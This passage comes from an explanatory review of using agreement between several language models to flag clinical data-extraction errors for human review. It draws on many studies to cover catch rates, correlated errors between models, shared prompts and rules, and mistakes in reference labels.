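That leaves 1,561 items with a leading answer. The answer was wrong in meaning for 223 of them: 43 where four models agreed, 90 where three agreed and 90 where two agreed. The next table shows the results of applying three acceptance rules to these items. A clinician would check the flagged items, and the catch rates are calculated from the study's counts.

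| Accepted without review | Flagged | Exact-match errors caught | Errors of meaning caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three models agree | 321 (21%) | 226 of 511 (44%) | 90 of 223 (40%) |
| All four agree | 651 (42%) | 382 of 511 (75%) | 180 of 223 (81%) |
| All four agree and the field is simple | 1,037 (66%) | 493 of 511 (96%) | not published |

Moving from three models to four doubles both the number of flags and the number of errors of meaning caught. Flag precision stays at 28% because, in this study, one dissenting model was as strong a warning as two. The leading answer was right in meaning 72.7% of the time when three of the four models agreed and 72.0% when only two did.

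The 81% probably overstates how well the method catches errors. The program flagged answers using a strict comparison of wording, while the reviewers who counted errors were more lenient. Some of the 180 errors may therefore have been flagged only because the models worded the same wrong answer differently. Comparing answers by meaning would give clinicians fewer items to check, but it could also leave some of those errors unflagged. The strict comparison certainly produced many unnecessary flags. On the 345 items where all four answers differed, at least one answer matched the reference in meaning 96.2% of the time.

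### Where agreement is least reliable

The neuroimaging team sorted the 22 fields by how much interpretation they need before running its analysis. When all four models gave the same answer, it was correct by exact match on 506 of 524 simple items (96.6%), 267 of 365 medium ones (73.2%) and 8 of 21 complex ones (38.1%). The last percentage is very uncertain because the models almost never agreed on a complex field.

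Medium fields account for 98 of the 129 mismatches among answers on which all the models agreed, and complex fields for only 13. On complex fields, the models disagreed so often that nearly every answer goes to a person anyway. On medium fields, they agreed about half the time, and more than a quarter of those agreed answers failed to match. Some of these mismatches are only differences in wording, and the study does not report how many in each group are errors of meaning.

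The kind of field also mattered more than the number of models that agreed. When three models agreed on a simple field, they were right 83.5% of the time, more often than when all four agreed on a medium one. A rule that required the same level of agreement for every field would therefore accept some less reliable answers and send some more reliable ones to a clinician.

Reliability can also vary within one field, depending on which answer the models agree on. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, asked models whether each of 300 patient messages to an online medical service needed self-care, a routine visit, an urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Judging urgency is harder than finding a stated fact in a report.

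In five pairs of models, the two models disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time. Two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, were the most accurate pair when they agreed, which they did on 192 messages.

| Label on which both models agreed | Messages | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 72 | 92% |
| Routine visit | 41 | 63% |
| Urgent review | 59 | 24% |
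| Emergency | 20 | 45% |

The other four pairs showed the same pattern, with 91% to 98% of agreed self-care labels correct and 25% to 27% of agreed urgent ones. Only 37 of the 300 messages were urgent in the reference standard, yet Llama and Qwen agreed on that label 59 times. The prompt told every model to choose the more serious label when in doubt, which may have led both to the same wrong answer. If so, many of these mistakes would lead to an unnecessary review rather than a missed emergency. The reference standard may also contain errors, because the two researchers who settled it did not have clinicians confirm the labels.

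Llama was wrong on about 148 of the 300 messages. Checking only the messages where it disagreed with Qwen would catch 71 of those errors, or 48%. That is only modestly better than chance, since these messages make up 36% of the total and a random selection of the same size would catch about 36% of the errors.

Choosing messages by label as well as by disagreement catches many more errors. If a clinician also checks every message that both models label "urgent" or "emergency", as Zhou and Li recommend, the queue grows from 108 messages to 187 and the catch rate rises from 48% to 86%. Flag precision rises slightly, from 66% to 68%, because agreed urgent labels were wrong even more often than disputed ones. To find labels that are often wrong even when the models agree, a team has to check a sample of agreed answers for each possible value of a field.

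### Two agents that read the paper differently

Another way to make disagreement more informative is to give the two readers different access to the text. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 133-column table from papers on prostate cancer trials. It uses agents, language models that can call on tools such as a search function. The first agent receives the whole paper, including images of its pages. The second has to search for the pages it needs and sees them only as text. Both run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they differ in what they see and not in how they were trained.

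A third agent extracts the values on its own, then receives the other two sets of answers and chooses the values for the table. The system flags cells where the first two agents differ and values that a separate check could not confirm on their cited page.

The queue held 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors, with a flag precision of 27%. Reviewing it would raise the table's accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% for a random selection of the same size. The searching agent alone was slightly more accurate than the full system, at 92.27%, and reviewing a random selection of its answers would raise that to 93.47%. The fairest estimate of the benefit is therefore 1.75 percentage points, the difference between 93.47% and 95.22%. These results assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the queue, and they rely on scoring by another language model.

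Ahuja and colleagues also calculated that always picking the better of the two agents' answers would give an accuracy of 93.21%, less than a percentage point above the searching agent alone. A reviewer can do better than that because the source paper may contain a value that neither agent found.

Many of the remaining errors were in cells that both agents had left empty. When Ahuja and colleagues added those cells to the queue, it grew to 63.4% of the table and accuracy reached 98.04%. Reviewing the first 15.6% of cells had raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while reviewing the next 47.8% raised it by only 2.8. Reviewing the same number of cells chosen at random from those remaining would have raised it by about 2.7, so a cell both agents left empty was hardly more likely to be wrong than any other unflagged cell. But these empty cells accounted for about a third of the accuracy the system had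 lost, and a queue based on disagreement alone leaves them out.

### From papers to patient records

A catch rate measured on papers may not hold for hospital records. A trial paper has been edited and usually gives its main results in tables. The models may also have been trained on the paper or on a review that summarizes it. In a patient's chart, an answer may depend on several notes by different people, or it may be missing. If agreement between models is a less reliable sign of correctness for fields that need more interpretation, it may be less reliable for charts than for papers.

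*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested how well models handle unprocessed charts. The models answered questions for an American College of Cardiology heart disease registry, using only the documents relevant to each question. They matched the human consensus exactly on 87% of answers, while two human abstractors agreed with each other about 98% of the time. The models' accuracy fell steadily as the questions became more ambiguous. These results don't show what share of the errors disagreement would catch, but they suggest that there are plenty to find.

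The largest test of paired models on hospital text concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries* (Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues, 2025) used 500 CT scan reports, half from Duke University's hospitals and half from MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records. Two clinicians separately labelled each report for the presence of findings such as a clot in a particular artery or strain on the right side of the heart, and a third settled the differences they could not resolve. Findings that a report did not mention, or mentioned as uncertain, counted as absent.

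The paper's methods compare the labels from two models, much as the other studies do, although it describes the second model as auditing the first one's extraction. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the primary model and Microsoft's Phi-4 as the second, the models differed on 3.7% of labels in the MIMIC-IV reports and 3.0% in the Duke reports. If a single difference sends the whole report to a clinician, the clinician would check 17.3% of the MIMIC-IV reports and 26.2% of the Duke reports.

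Of the MIMIC-IV flags, 58% had nothing to do with medicine because one of the models had returned output that a program could not read. At Duke, this happened in only 6% of flags. Llama was wrong in another 24% of the Duke flags, and in the remaining 70% Llama was right and Phi-4 was wrong. Flag precision at Duke was therefore between 24% and 30%, depending on which model produced the unreadable outputs.

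A better primary model led to fewer flags, but a smaller share of them caught its errors. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the primary model, disagreement flagged 4.6% of the Duke labels, and that model was wrong on at least 58% of those. With the 70-billion-parameter model, most flags came from the second model's mistakes. A hospital that upgrades only its primary model may therefore find its reviewers mostly confirming correct answers.

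The catch rate is unclear because the published figures conflict. Llama's reported accuracy is 0.96, so it was wrong on about 4% of labels. Its flagged errors make up less than 1% of the Duke labels, which would mean that the comparison caught only about a fifth of its errors. But Phi-4's reported accuracy is 0.98, and its flagged errors at Duke are enough to account for its 2% error rate. That would mean the models shared almost no errors, and the comparison caught nearly all of Llama's. Both accuracies are averages over the two sets of reports, which may explain some of the conflict.

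The models in Alwakeel and colleagues' study disagreed on fewer than 4% of labels. The paper treats this figure as a limit on the error left after accepting the agreed labels, but it doesn't measure how many of those labels were wrong. For most types of finding, the study reports that at least 90% of the labels both models marked "present" were correct, as were at least 95% of those both marked "absent", so up to one in ten agreed positives for these findings could be wrong. When Google's Gemma 3 replaced Phi-4, the models never agreed that certain rare findings were present, including a saddle embolus, a large clot where the main lung artery divides, so their agreement could confirm only that these findings were absent.

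*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared answers to two wordings of the same question instead of answers from two models. An oncologist reviewed the answers to 1,664 questions that an automatic grader had marked wrong, and found 48 clinically significant errors. Rewording the questions produced 35 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and the wrong answer was clinically significant in 16 of them. Checking these pairs could therefore catch at most a third of the 48 clinically significant errors. Pairs with two different wrong answers might reveal a few more.

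### Longer queues catch more errors

Two ways of counting the flagged errors connect the measures. As a share of all values, they equal the error rate multiplied by the catch rate. They also equal the share of values flagged multiplied by the flag precision. So:

catch rate = share flagged × flag precision ÷ error rate

For GPT-4-turbo in Khan and colleagues' study, the catch rate is 12.5% (share flagged) × 59% (flag precision) ÷ 12.6% (error rate), or about 58%. Flag precision cannot exceed 100%, so the catch rate cannot exceed the share flagged divided by the error rate. In the multiple sclerosis study, only three values lacked a majority, so checking them could have caught at most about 8% of the mismatches.

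The next table lists the studies from the shortest queue to the longest. A dagger marks a figure calculated from a study's published results rather than reported in them.

| Study | Text | What raises a flag | Share flagged | Catch rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poser and colleagues | Outpatient reports | No two of three models agree | 0.6%† | 0%† | no recorded answer |
| Alwakeel and colleagues, Duke | CT reports | Two models differ | 3.0% | about 20% to nearly 100%† | 24–30%† |
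| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Papers | Two models differ | 7–11%† | 23–50%† | 50–68%† |
| Khan and colleagues | Papers | Two models differ | 13% | 54–58%† | 50–59%† |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, seven fields | Biopsy reports | Two models differ | 13–15%† | 38–54%† | 48–57%† |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Papers | Two agents differ, or a value is unconfirmed | 16% | 40% | 27% |
| *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* | Papers | Fewer than three of four models agree | 21%† | 40%† | 28%† |
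| Zhou and Li, Llama and Qwen | Patient messages | Two models differ | 36% | 48%† | 66%† |
| *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* | Papers | Any of four models differs | 42%† | 81%† | 28%† |

The gap between the "share flagged" and "catch rate" columns shows how much better disagreement is at catching errors than a random queue of the same length. The gap is widest for Khan and colleagues, with 13% flagged and 54–58% of errors caught, and narrow for the patient messages, with 36% and 48%.

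Comparing rows is risky because the studies differ in their texts, their models and what they count as an error. The clearest evidence that longer queues catch more errors comes from comparing flagging rules within the same study. In the neuroimaging study, flagging twice as many items caught twice as many errors of meaning. In EviSearch, a queue four times as long recovered about 76% of the lost accuracy instead of 42%.

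## Why do different models make the same mistake?

A queue based on disagreement leaves out any wrong answer that all the models give, however long the queue is. At Great Ormond Street there were up to 504 such answers. If one model is wrong on 10% of yes/no fields and another on 8%, independent errors would coincide on only 10% × 8% = 0.8% of fields. But the models' errors are not fully independent, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text, usually follow the same instructions, and read the same unclear sentences.

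### How shared errors lower the catch rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of items on which two models are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The correlation between the errors, r, is 0 if they are independent and rises as the models err on more of the same items. The first part of the sum is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from correlation. On a yes/no field, two wrong answers always match (leaving blanks aside), so disagreement exposes only the errors that the models do not share:

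share of the better model's errors exposed = 1 − (both wrong ÷ the smaller error rate)

If the better model is the primary model, this share is the catch rate.

With error rates of 10% and 8%, the square root is about 0.081. If the correlation is 0.3, both models are wrong on 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.081, or about 3.2% of fields. Out of 1,000 fields, the better model gets 80 wrong. The other model shares 32 of those 80 errors, so disagreement exposes the remaining 48, or about 60%. If the errors were independent, disagreement would expose 72, or 90%. The table gives the results for other correlations.

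| Correlation | Both wrong, per 1,000 fields | Better model's 80 errors exposed | Fields flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 72 (90%) | 164 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 64 (80%) | 148 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 48 (60%) | 115 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 31 (39%) | 83 |
| 0.88 (the maximum) | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The review queue gets shorter as the models' errors become more correlated. A hospital that replaces its second model and sees fewer disagreements may therefore think the new model is more accurate, when it only shares more of the primary model's mistakes.

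Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is, which here means 8% of fields. For any pair accurate enough to use, the overlap could also be as low as zero. A team that knows only the two error rates, 10% and 8%, therefore cannot tell whether disagreement will expose all of the better model's errors or none of them. If both models have the same error rate p, the formula simplifies to a catch rate of (1 − p) × (1 − r), which is close to 1 − r when the models are accurate.

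The correlation between two models' errors can vary widely from field to field. At Great Ormond Street, the published counts for the four yes/no fields imply a correlation of 0.29 for other abnormalities of the glomeruli, 0.67 for the medulla, 0.72 for the cortex and 0.80 for transplant status. A team that measured the correlation only on the glomeruli field would have badly overestimated how many transplant errors its queue would catch.

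Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims from five general, non-clinical datasets. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. Their main tests used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors.

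### When two wrong answers can differ

The formula gives the rate at which both models are wrong. When the answer is a count, a date or a diagnosis, two wrong models may still give different answers, and the extraction is then flagged. The number of errors on which the models agree therefore also depends on how often they give the same wrong answer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

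In the example with a correlation of 0.3, both models were wrong on 32 of 1,000 fields. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those fields, they would agree on 19 errors, and disagreement would expose 76% of the better model's errors. If they gave the same wrong answer on 42% of them, disagreement would expose 83%, compared with 60% if they always gave the same wrong answer. These rates of agreement may not hold for clinical text, where a report often contains one wrong value that is especially easy to mistake for the right one, such as the size of the whole thyroid lobe next to the size of the tumour.

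More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm, a shared developer was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in how often two models did this. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the increase was about 13.5 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were 7 points for a shared developer and 5 points for accuracy. A hospital that upgrades both its models should therefore expect fewer errors in total, but comparing the models' answers may miss a larger share of those that remain. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern, because where the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

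Having several possible answers also helps reveal errors when more than two models read the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22, so a queue that flags any difference would have included those 22.

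Such a queue would be very long, however. With the most accurate of the nine models as the primary model, it would catch 253 of that model's 282 errors (90%) but contain 681 of the 1,000 items.

### Causes in the models and in the record

Companies train their models in similar ways and probably on much of the same text, which may lead the models to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or underlying architecture shared more errors, which fits this explanation, although their regression did not measure training data itself. Models can also be related without a buyer knowing it. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between a model from Google and one from the company Writer, but the two chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A hospital that paired these two would gain little from the second model.

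The extreme case is comparing a model with itself. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled one model eight times on medical exam questions, and 13.4% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Models from different companies also choose the same wrong answers. In an exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that OpenAI's models and two smaller Claude models did so more often than chance would predict.

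Shared habits can lead models to make the same clinical error. In pathology reports on prostate cancer, "pN1" means that the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, while "Pn1" means that it has grown around nerves. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* reports that models often confused the two. They answered pN1 when a pathology report contained Pn1 but did not mention lymph nodes. Two models that make this mistake will agree that the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes when the report does not say so.

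Models can also share a bias towards one answer. In Kohli's study, "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items, but models chose it in 51% of their errors on the items that all nine got wrong. In the study of patient messages, models agreed too often on "urgent", perhaps because of a similar bias or because of the prompt.

#### Unclear text

Some passages mislead people as well as models. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model failed in eight cases, and at least one of two human reviewers also made an error in four of them. A physician might write that a patient "may benefit from" radiotherapy, depending on test results, or describe several lesions when only some would be treated. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often model and human errors overlap. In a larger study, *A medically grounded LLM agent–based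 tool to detect patient safety events*, expert reviewers disagreed on 28 of 300 cases, and some of the system's errors arose where the notes and the structured data conflicted.

Shared errors may also cluster in particular documents. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both incorrect on 15 fields from eight surgical papers, and Vivekanantha and colleagues' per-paper figures imply that six of the 15 came from one paper. If clinical records follow the same pattern, a reviewer who finds an error the models agreed on should check the other fields in that record too.

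Item difficulty explained only a small part of the shared errors in Kohli's study. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent, and differences in how much people disagreed about the items accounted for only 7% to 14% of that gap. The models' errors were correlated even on items where at least 80 of 100 human annotators gave the same answer. Clinical notes are longer and often less clear than the sentence pairs in the study, so difficulty could matter more for them.

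#### Mistakes in the record itself

A model can read a report accurately and still extract a false value if the report itself is wrong. If a report says a fracture of the left wrist is on the right, every model that reads it accurately will extract "right". *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* used 10,000 radiology samples, of which 120 contained left-right errors.

These errors are especially hard to detect because people usually label a reference standard by reading the same reports. Their labels will contain "right" too, so the models will appear to be correct. A clinician who checks the value against the report will also confirm it. Finding the mistake requires another source, such as the image, the original request for the scan or a later note.

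### Causes in the shared instructions

Models in the same system usually receive the same passages, prompt and rules, and the same program processes their answers. If any of these is wrong, all the models can make the same mistake. The best measurement of this comes from a finance study, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026). It used four models to decide whether each of 15,600 annual reports by American companies stated a numerical limit that the company had to meet under a loan, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Although the study is not clinical, its system resembles those that hospitals use. Keyword rules selected the passages, every model received the same prompt, and a program checked the answers.

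Gun changed one rule without rerunning the models, so that limits stated in attached loan agreements counted as well as those in the main report. This raised the share of filings with a limit by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but changed disagreement between pairs of models by at most 0.30 points. It also reduced the measured increase in the share of filings with a limit between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 from about 13 points to less than 8.

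Simple subtraction shows why disagreement barely moved. For an extracted number:

- model 1's answer = true value + shared error + model 1's own error
- model 2's answer = true value + shared error + model 2's own error
- difference = model 1's own error − model 2's own error

An error that both models share does not make them disagree, however large it is. If a guideline leads both models to add 5 mm to every tumour measurement, they can still agree perfectly.

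Gun had two additional language models read a sample of filings in full to find out how many limits the original four had all missed, and personally settled the cases on which the two disagreed. An estimated 5% of the filings that all four models had marked as having no limit did state one (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%), though the two additional models could also have made shared errors. The main sample contained 16 such misses, and Gun traced all of them to rules that the four models shared. The right-hand column of the table gives hypothetical examples of how a similar rule could fail in a hospital.

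| Why all four models missed the limit | Misses | How the same thing could happen in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of condition | 8 | The guidelines define rejection but do not mention suspected rejection |
| The keyword rules did not select the passage | 5 | The search skips the one letter that mentions a transplant |
| The program dropped limits written as formulas | 2 | The program drops "11 + 7" because it accepts only single numbers |
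| The program could not match a quotation that ran across a page break | 1 | A page header interrupts the sentence that gives the tumour size |

In the last case, all four models extracted the limit correctly. The program deleted it because the page number and header interrupted the sentence in the filing but not in the models' quotations. A team that looked only at the final database would probably have blamed the models, but replacing them would not have helped.

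Statistical methods that estimate the truth from agreement have the same weakness. Gun fitted Dawid and Skene's method to the four models' answers. When all four models found no limit in a filing, the method estimated a probability below 0.01% that it had one, compared with 5% estimated from reading the filings.

A shared rule can sometimes increase disagreement. Another rule in the system discarded a limit if the model had labelled it as belonging to something other than a loan. The models labelled many limits differently, so disagreement fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points when Gun removed this rule. Even so, all four models had wrongly discarded loan limits in the same 56 filings.

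### Does a different second model help?

The easiest remedy, choosing a model from another company, has little effect on its own. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. This rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

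The formula shows that a lower correlation does not always help. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 8% of fields and the second on 10%, with a correlation of 0.3. A team then replaces the second model with one from another family that is wrong on 16% of fields but has a correlation of 0.2. The number of fields that both models get wrong barely changes, from about 32 to 33 per 1,000, but the queue grows from 115 fields to 175 because the new model makes more mistakes.

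Kohli's results are similar. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) also found only slightly lower correlations across families (0.46) than within them (0.53) on a mixture of subjects.

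Adding more models has diminishing returns. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

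Sometimes every model also fails on the same item. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 problems. That was about two and a half times the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so measuring pairs can underestimate how often a large group will all fail together. The models may have given different wrong answers, so comparing them could still flag these problems for review, but the reviewer would not find the right answer among them.

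#### Another kind of model

A program that follows hand-written rules may share fewer errors with a language model than a second language model would, because it works so differently. The strongest clinical evidence is from Great Ormond Street, where comparing Gemma's answers with the rules would have flagged far more of its errors about the medulla than comparing them with Llama's did, though the rules were too inaccurate for some other fields.

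*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) combined rules with a language model on 2,923 CT reports that radiologists had written from a template for pulmonary embolism. The rules accepted a field if its text exactly matched a permitted value, and the model handled the fields they rejected. The combination was 99.8% accurate. The rules alone had an F1 score (which combines missed and false findings) of 0.81, and the best models alone had 0.98.

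This shows that a model can repair failures that rules detect, but not how often the model and the rules make the same error, because the system did not compare their answers. The reference standard also included the values that the rules accepted, on the assumption that they were correct. Fink and colleagues checked 400 of those values and found no errors, so the standard was probably reliable. However, exact rules work much better on a template than on ordinary prose.

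Teams could also use a smaller classifier trained on clinical text, but it may make mistakes on the same reports. In the study of left/right errors, GPT-4o and the much smaller ClinicalBERT both performed well on reports of a single examination but raised many more false alarms on reports that combined several.

Gorbett and colleagues also compared the models' written answers with probes, which read the claims in a different way. After adjusting for how often each method answered "true", they found that the models both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, while the probes both accepted 9.1%. Almost all of this improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the written ones. A more accurate second reader can therefore reduce agreed errors even if it is no more independent.

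### Different prompts and different views of the record

Changing the prompt varies the answers less than changing the model does. In Murin's study of discharge summaries, rewording the prompt changed the extracted main reason for admission in about one summary in eight, while switching to a larger model changed it in far more. In the Finnish study of patient records, rewording the questions could expose only a minority of the clinically significant errors.

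Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, and none of these changed the correlation by more than 0.01. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. All nine models received the same new prompt in each test, so the results do not show what would happen if each model had its own. Separate prompts could prevent a badly worded question from misleading both models, but if the same person writes both prompts from the same guidelines, a mistake in the guidelines will remain in both.

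Giving the models different parts of the record is more promising when the first model may not have received the relevant passage. In Gun's study, a model from outside the system received the same selected passages as the original four, so it could not find limits missing from them. The readers that received the full filings did find such limits. In EviSearch, comparing two agents with different access to the paper also found more errors than random checking would have. Neither study used patient records. A hospital could test the idea cheaply by giving the second model the full chart for a sample of patients and counting how many "not documented" answers change.

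A second source can also reveal mistakes in the record. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) introduces a benchmark for checking whether clinical notes agree with the structured tables in a patient's electronic record, and a system in which a language model looks up the relevant table entries. If a note gives one dose and the prescription table another, comparing them reveals a conflict that any number of models reading only the note would miss. Someone still has to decide which source is right, and the comparison won't reveal an error that a clinician copied from one source to the other.

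### Logical checks between fields

Some combinations of answers are impossible, even when models agree on them. A biopsy cannot contain more scarred glomeruli than total glomeruli, and a kidney that is not a transplant cannot be undergoing transplant rejection. A program can flag these combinations without labels or a second model. Fink and colleagues built such checks into their rules, which rejected fields that contradicted the report's overall finding on pulmonary embolism. The rules rejected 769 of 40,922 fields because of contradictions, free-text additions or other departures from the template. Radiologists could supply a valid value for 647 of the rejected fields.

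Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors without labels by asking models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both claims in the same pair share an error.

For example, suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions prove that they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are wrong but consistent, and the check cannot prove that the models share an error. In the tests, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that models agreed on in written answers, depending on the dataset.

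A hospital could ask each model separately whether a kidney is a transplant and whether it is the patient's own, and flag any report for which a model answers yes to both. No clinical study described here has measured how many of the errors that models share this would catch. It would not catch the error in the invented biopsy report, where both models recorded a transplant and a wrong diagnosis of acute rejection, because those two answers are consistent with each other.

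Since each of these remedies misses some errors that the models share, Gun recommends also reading a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. Young and colleagues conclude that human oversight of their four models is needed mainly for these rare shared errors. Fink and colleagues used the "rule of three" to relate sample size to error rate. If a sample of n answers contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show that fewer than 1% of agreed answers are wrong, a reviewer would therefore have to check about 300 and find no errors. Because the correlation between models' errors can vary widely from field to field, an important field such as transplant status needs its own sample.

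## What does a mismatch with the reference standard show?

A reference mismatch does not always mean the model is wrong. The label may be wrong instead, both answers may be acceptable, or the record may be too unclear to determine the correct answer. The table gives an example of each, using variations on the invented biopsy report.

| Cause | Label | Model's answer | What the report contains | Useful response |
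|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | BK virus nephropathy | acute rejection | The referring doctor suspected rejection, but the pathologist concluded BK virus nephropathy | Change the prompt or the model |
| Label error | 11 glomeruli | 18 glomeruli | Two cores, with 11 and 7 glomeruli | Correct the label |
| Two acceptable answers | BK virus nephropathy | polyomavirus nephropathy | Either name fits | Add the synonym to the list |
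| Unclear record | moderate damage | mild damage | Damage to "about a quarter" of the cortex, where "moderate" starts at 26% | Write a rule for borderline values |

A team that counts all four as model errors will misjudge the model's accuracy and may rewrite a prompt that already works.

### Re-reading the mismatches

Someone has to go back to the record to separate the causes. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested a system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Some questions, such as whether a patient was currently taking a certain drug, needed a single document. Others, such as whether the patient qualified for a certain cell therapy, needed evidence from years of records. On one run, 115 of the system's 469 answers did not fully match the experts' reference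 answers, and a senior haematologist classified all 115.

| Haematologist's verdict | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Clinically significant model error | 33 (29%) |
| Clinically insignificant model error | 24 (21%) |
| Model partly correct | 6 (5%) |
| Both answers defensible, or the record ambiguous | 39 (34%) |
| Label wrong, model right | 11 (10%) |
| System failed to produce an answer | 2 (2%) |

The model had not made an error in 50 of the 115 cases (43%). The proportion was 36% for questions that needed a single document and 56% for those that combined several criteria. A raw mismatch rate therefore overstates the model's error rate most on the fields that need the most interpretation.

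The haematologist's verdicts are also judgements. A second oncologist classified 46 of the mismatches without seeing those verdicts. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the two reviewers was 0.67 across the six categories and 0.80 when Moll and colleagues merged these into three levels of severity. The haematologist had also written the questions and settled the experts' disagreements over the reference answers, so was partly reviewing their own earlier decisions.

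In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), GPT-5.2 was asked which of 17 neurological features were present in each of 100 notes. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist had labelled the same notes and disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 labels. The neurologist settled these disagreements and chose the student's answer in 72 of them. Re-reading a note to check a label is easier when the model quotes its evidence.

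The team then re-read the passages that GPT-5.2 had quoted for features missing from the reference standard, and found no clear inventions. Some of the model's errors involved symptoms that had resolved or that it had inferred from a patient's medication. Other passages were probably valid evidence that the human labels had missed. The team did not review features that the model had marked absent, because the model had given no quotations for them. The re-reading could therefore reveal findings that people had overlooked, but not those they had wrongly recorded.

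*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a study of prostate cancer scans, divides discrepancies into unclear sources, annotator errors and extraction errors. Changing the prompt can fix only the extraction errors, so sorting the causes field by field shows where a new prompt might help.

### How often are the labels wrong?

Labels from routine work can contain many errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model to read German notes on 100 men who had received radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The model filled in up to 61 fields per patient, and the team compared the results with a research database that nurses and physicians had already completed. They developed the prompts on the first 90 patients and tested them on the last ten.

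On the test patients, 83.8% of the values matched the database. In 8.6%, the model gave a different specific value. In another 5.5%, it gave a value where the database had "unknown" or nothing, and in 2% it gave "unknown" where the database had a value. So only about half of the mismatches were conflicts between two specific values.

A medical physicist also checked the test patients' database entries and found that about 7.5% needed correction, most often the date of diagnosis and the date of a baseline assessment. The team scored the model against the corrected values, so these errors do not explain the 8.6%. The physicist checked more than the mismatches, so the 7.5% is a fairer estimate of errors in routine data than most, but it comes from only ten patients.

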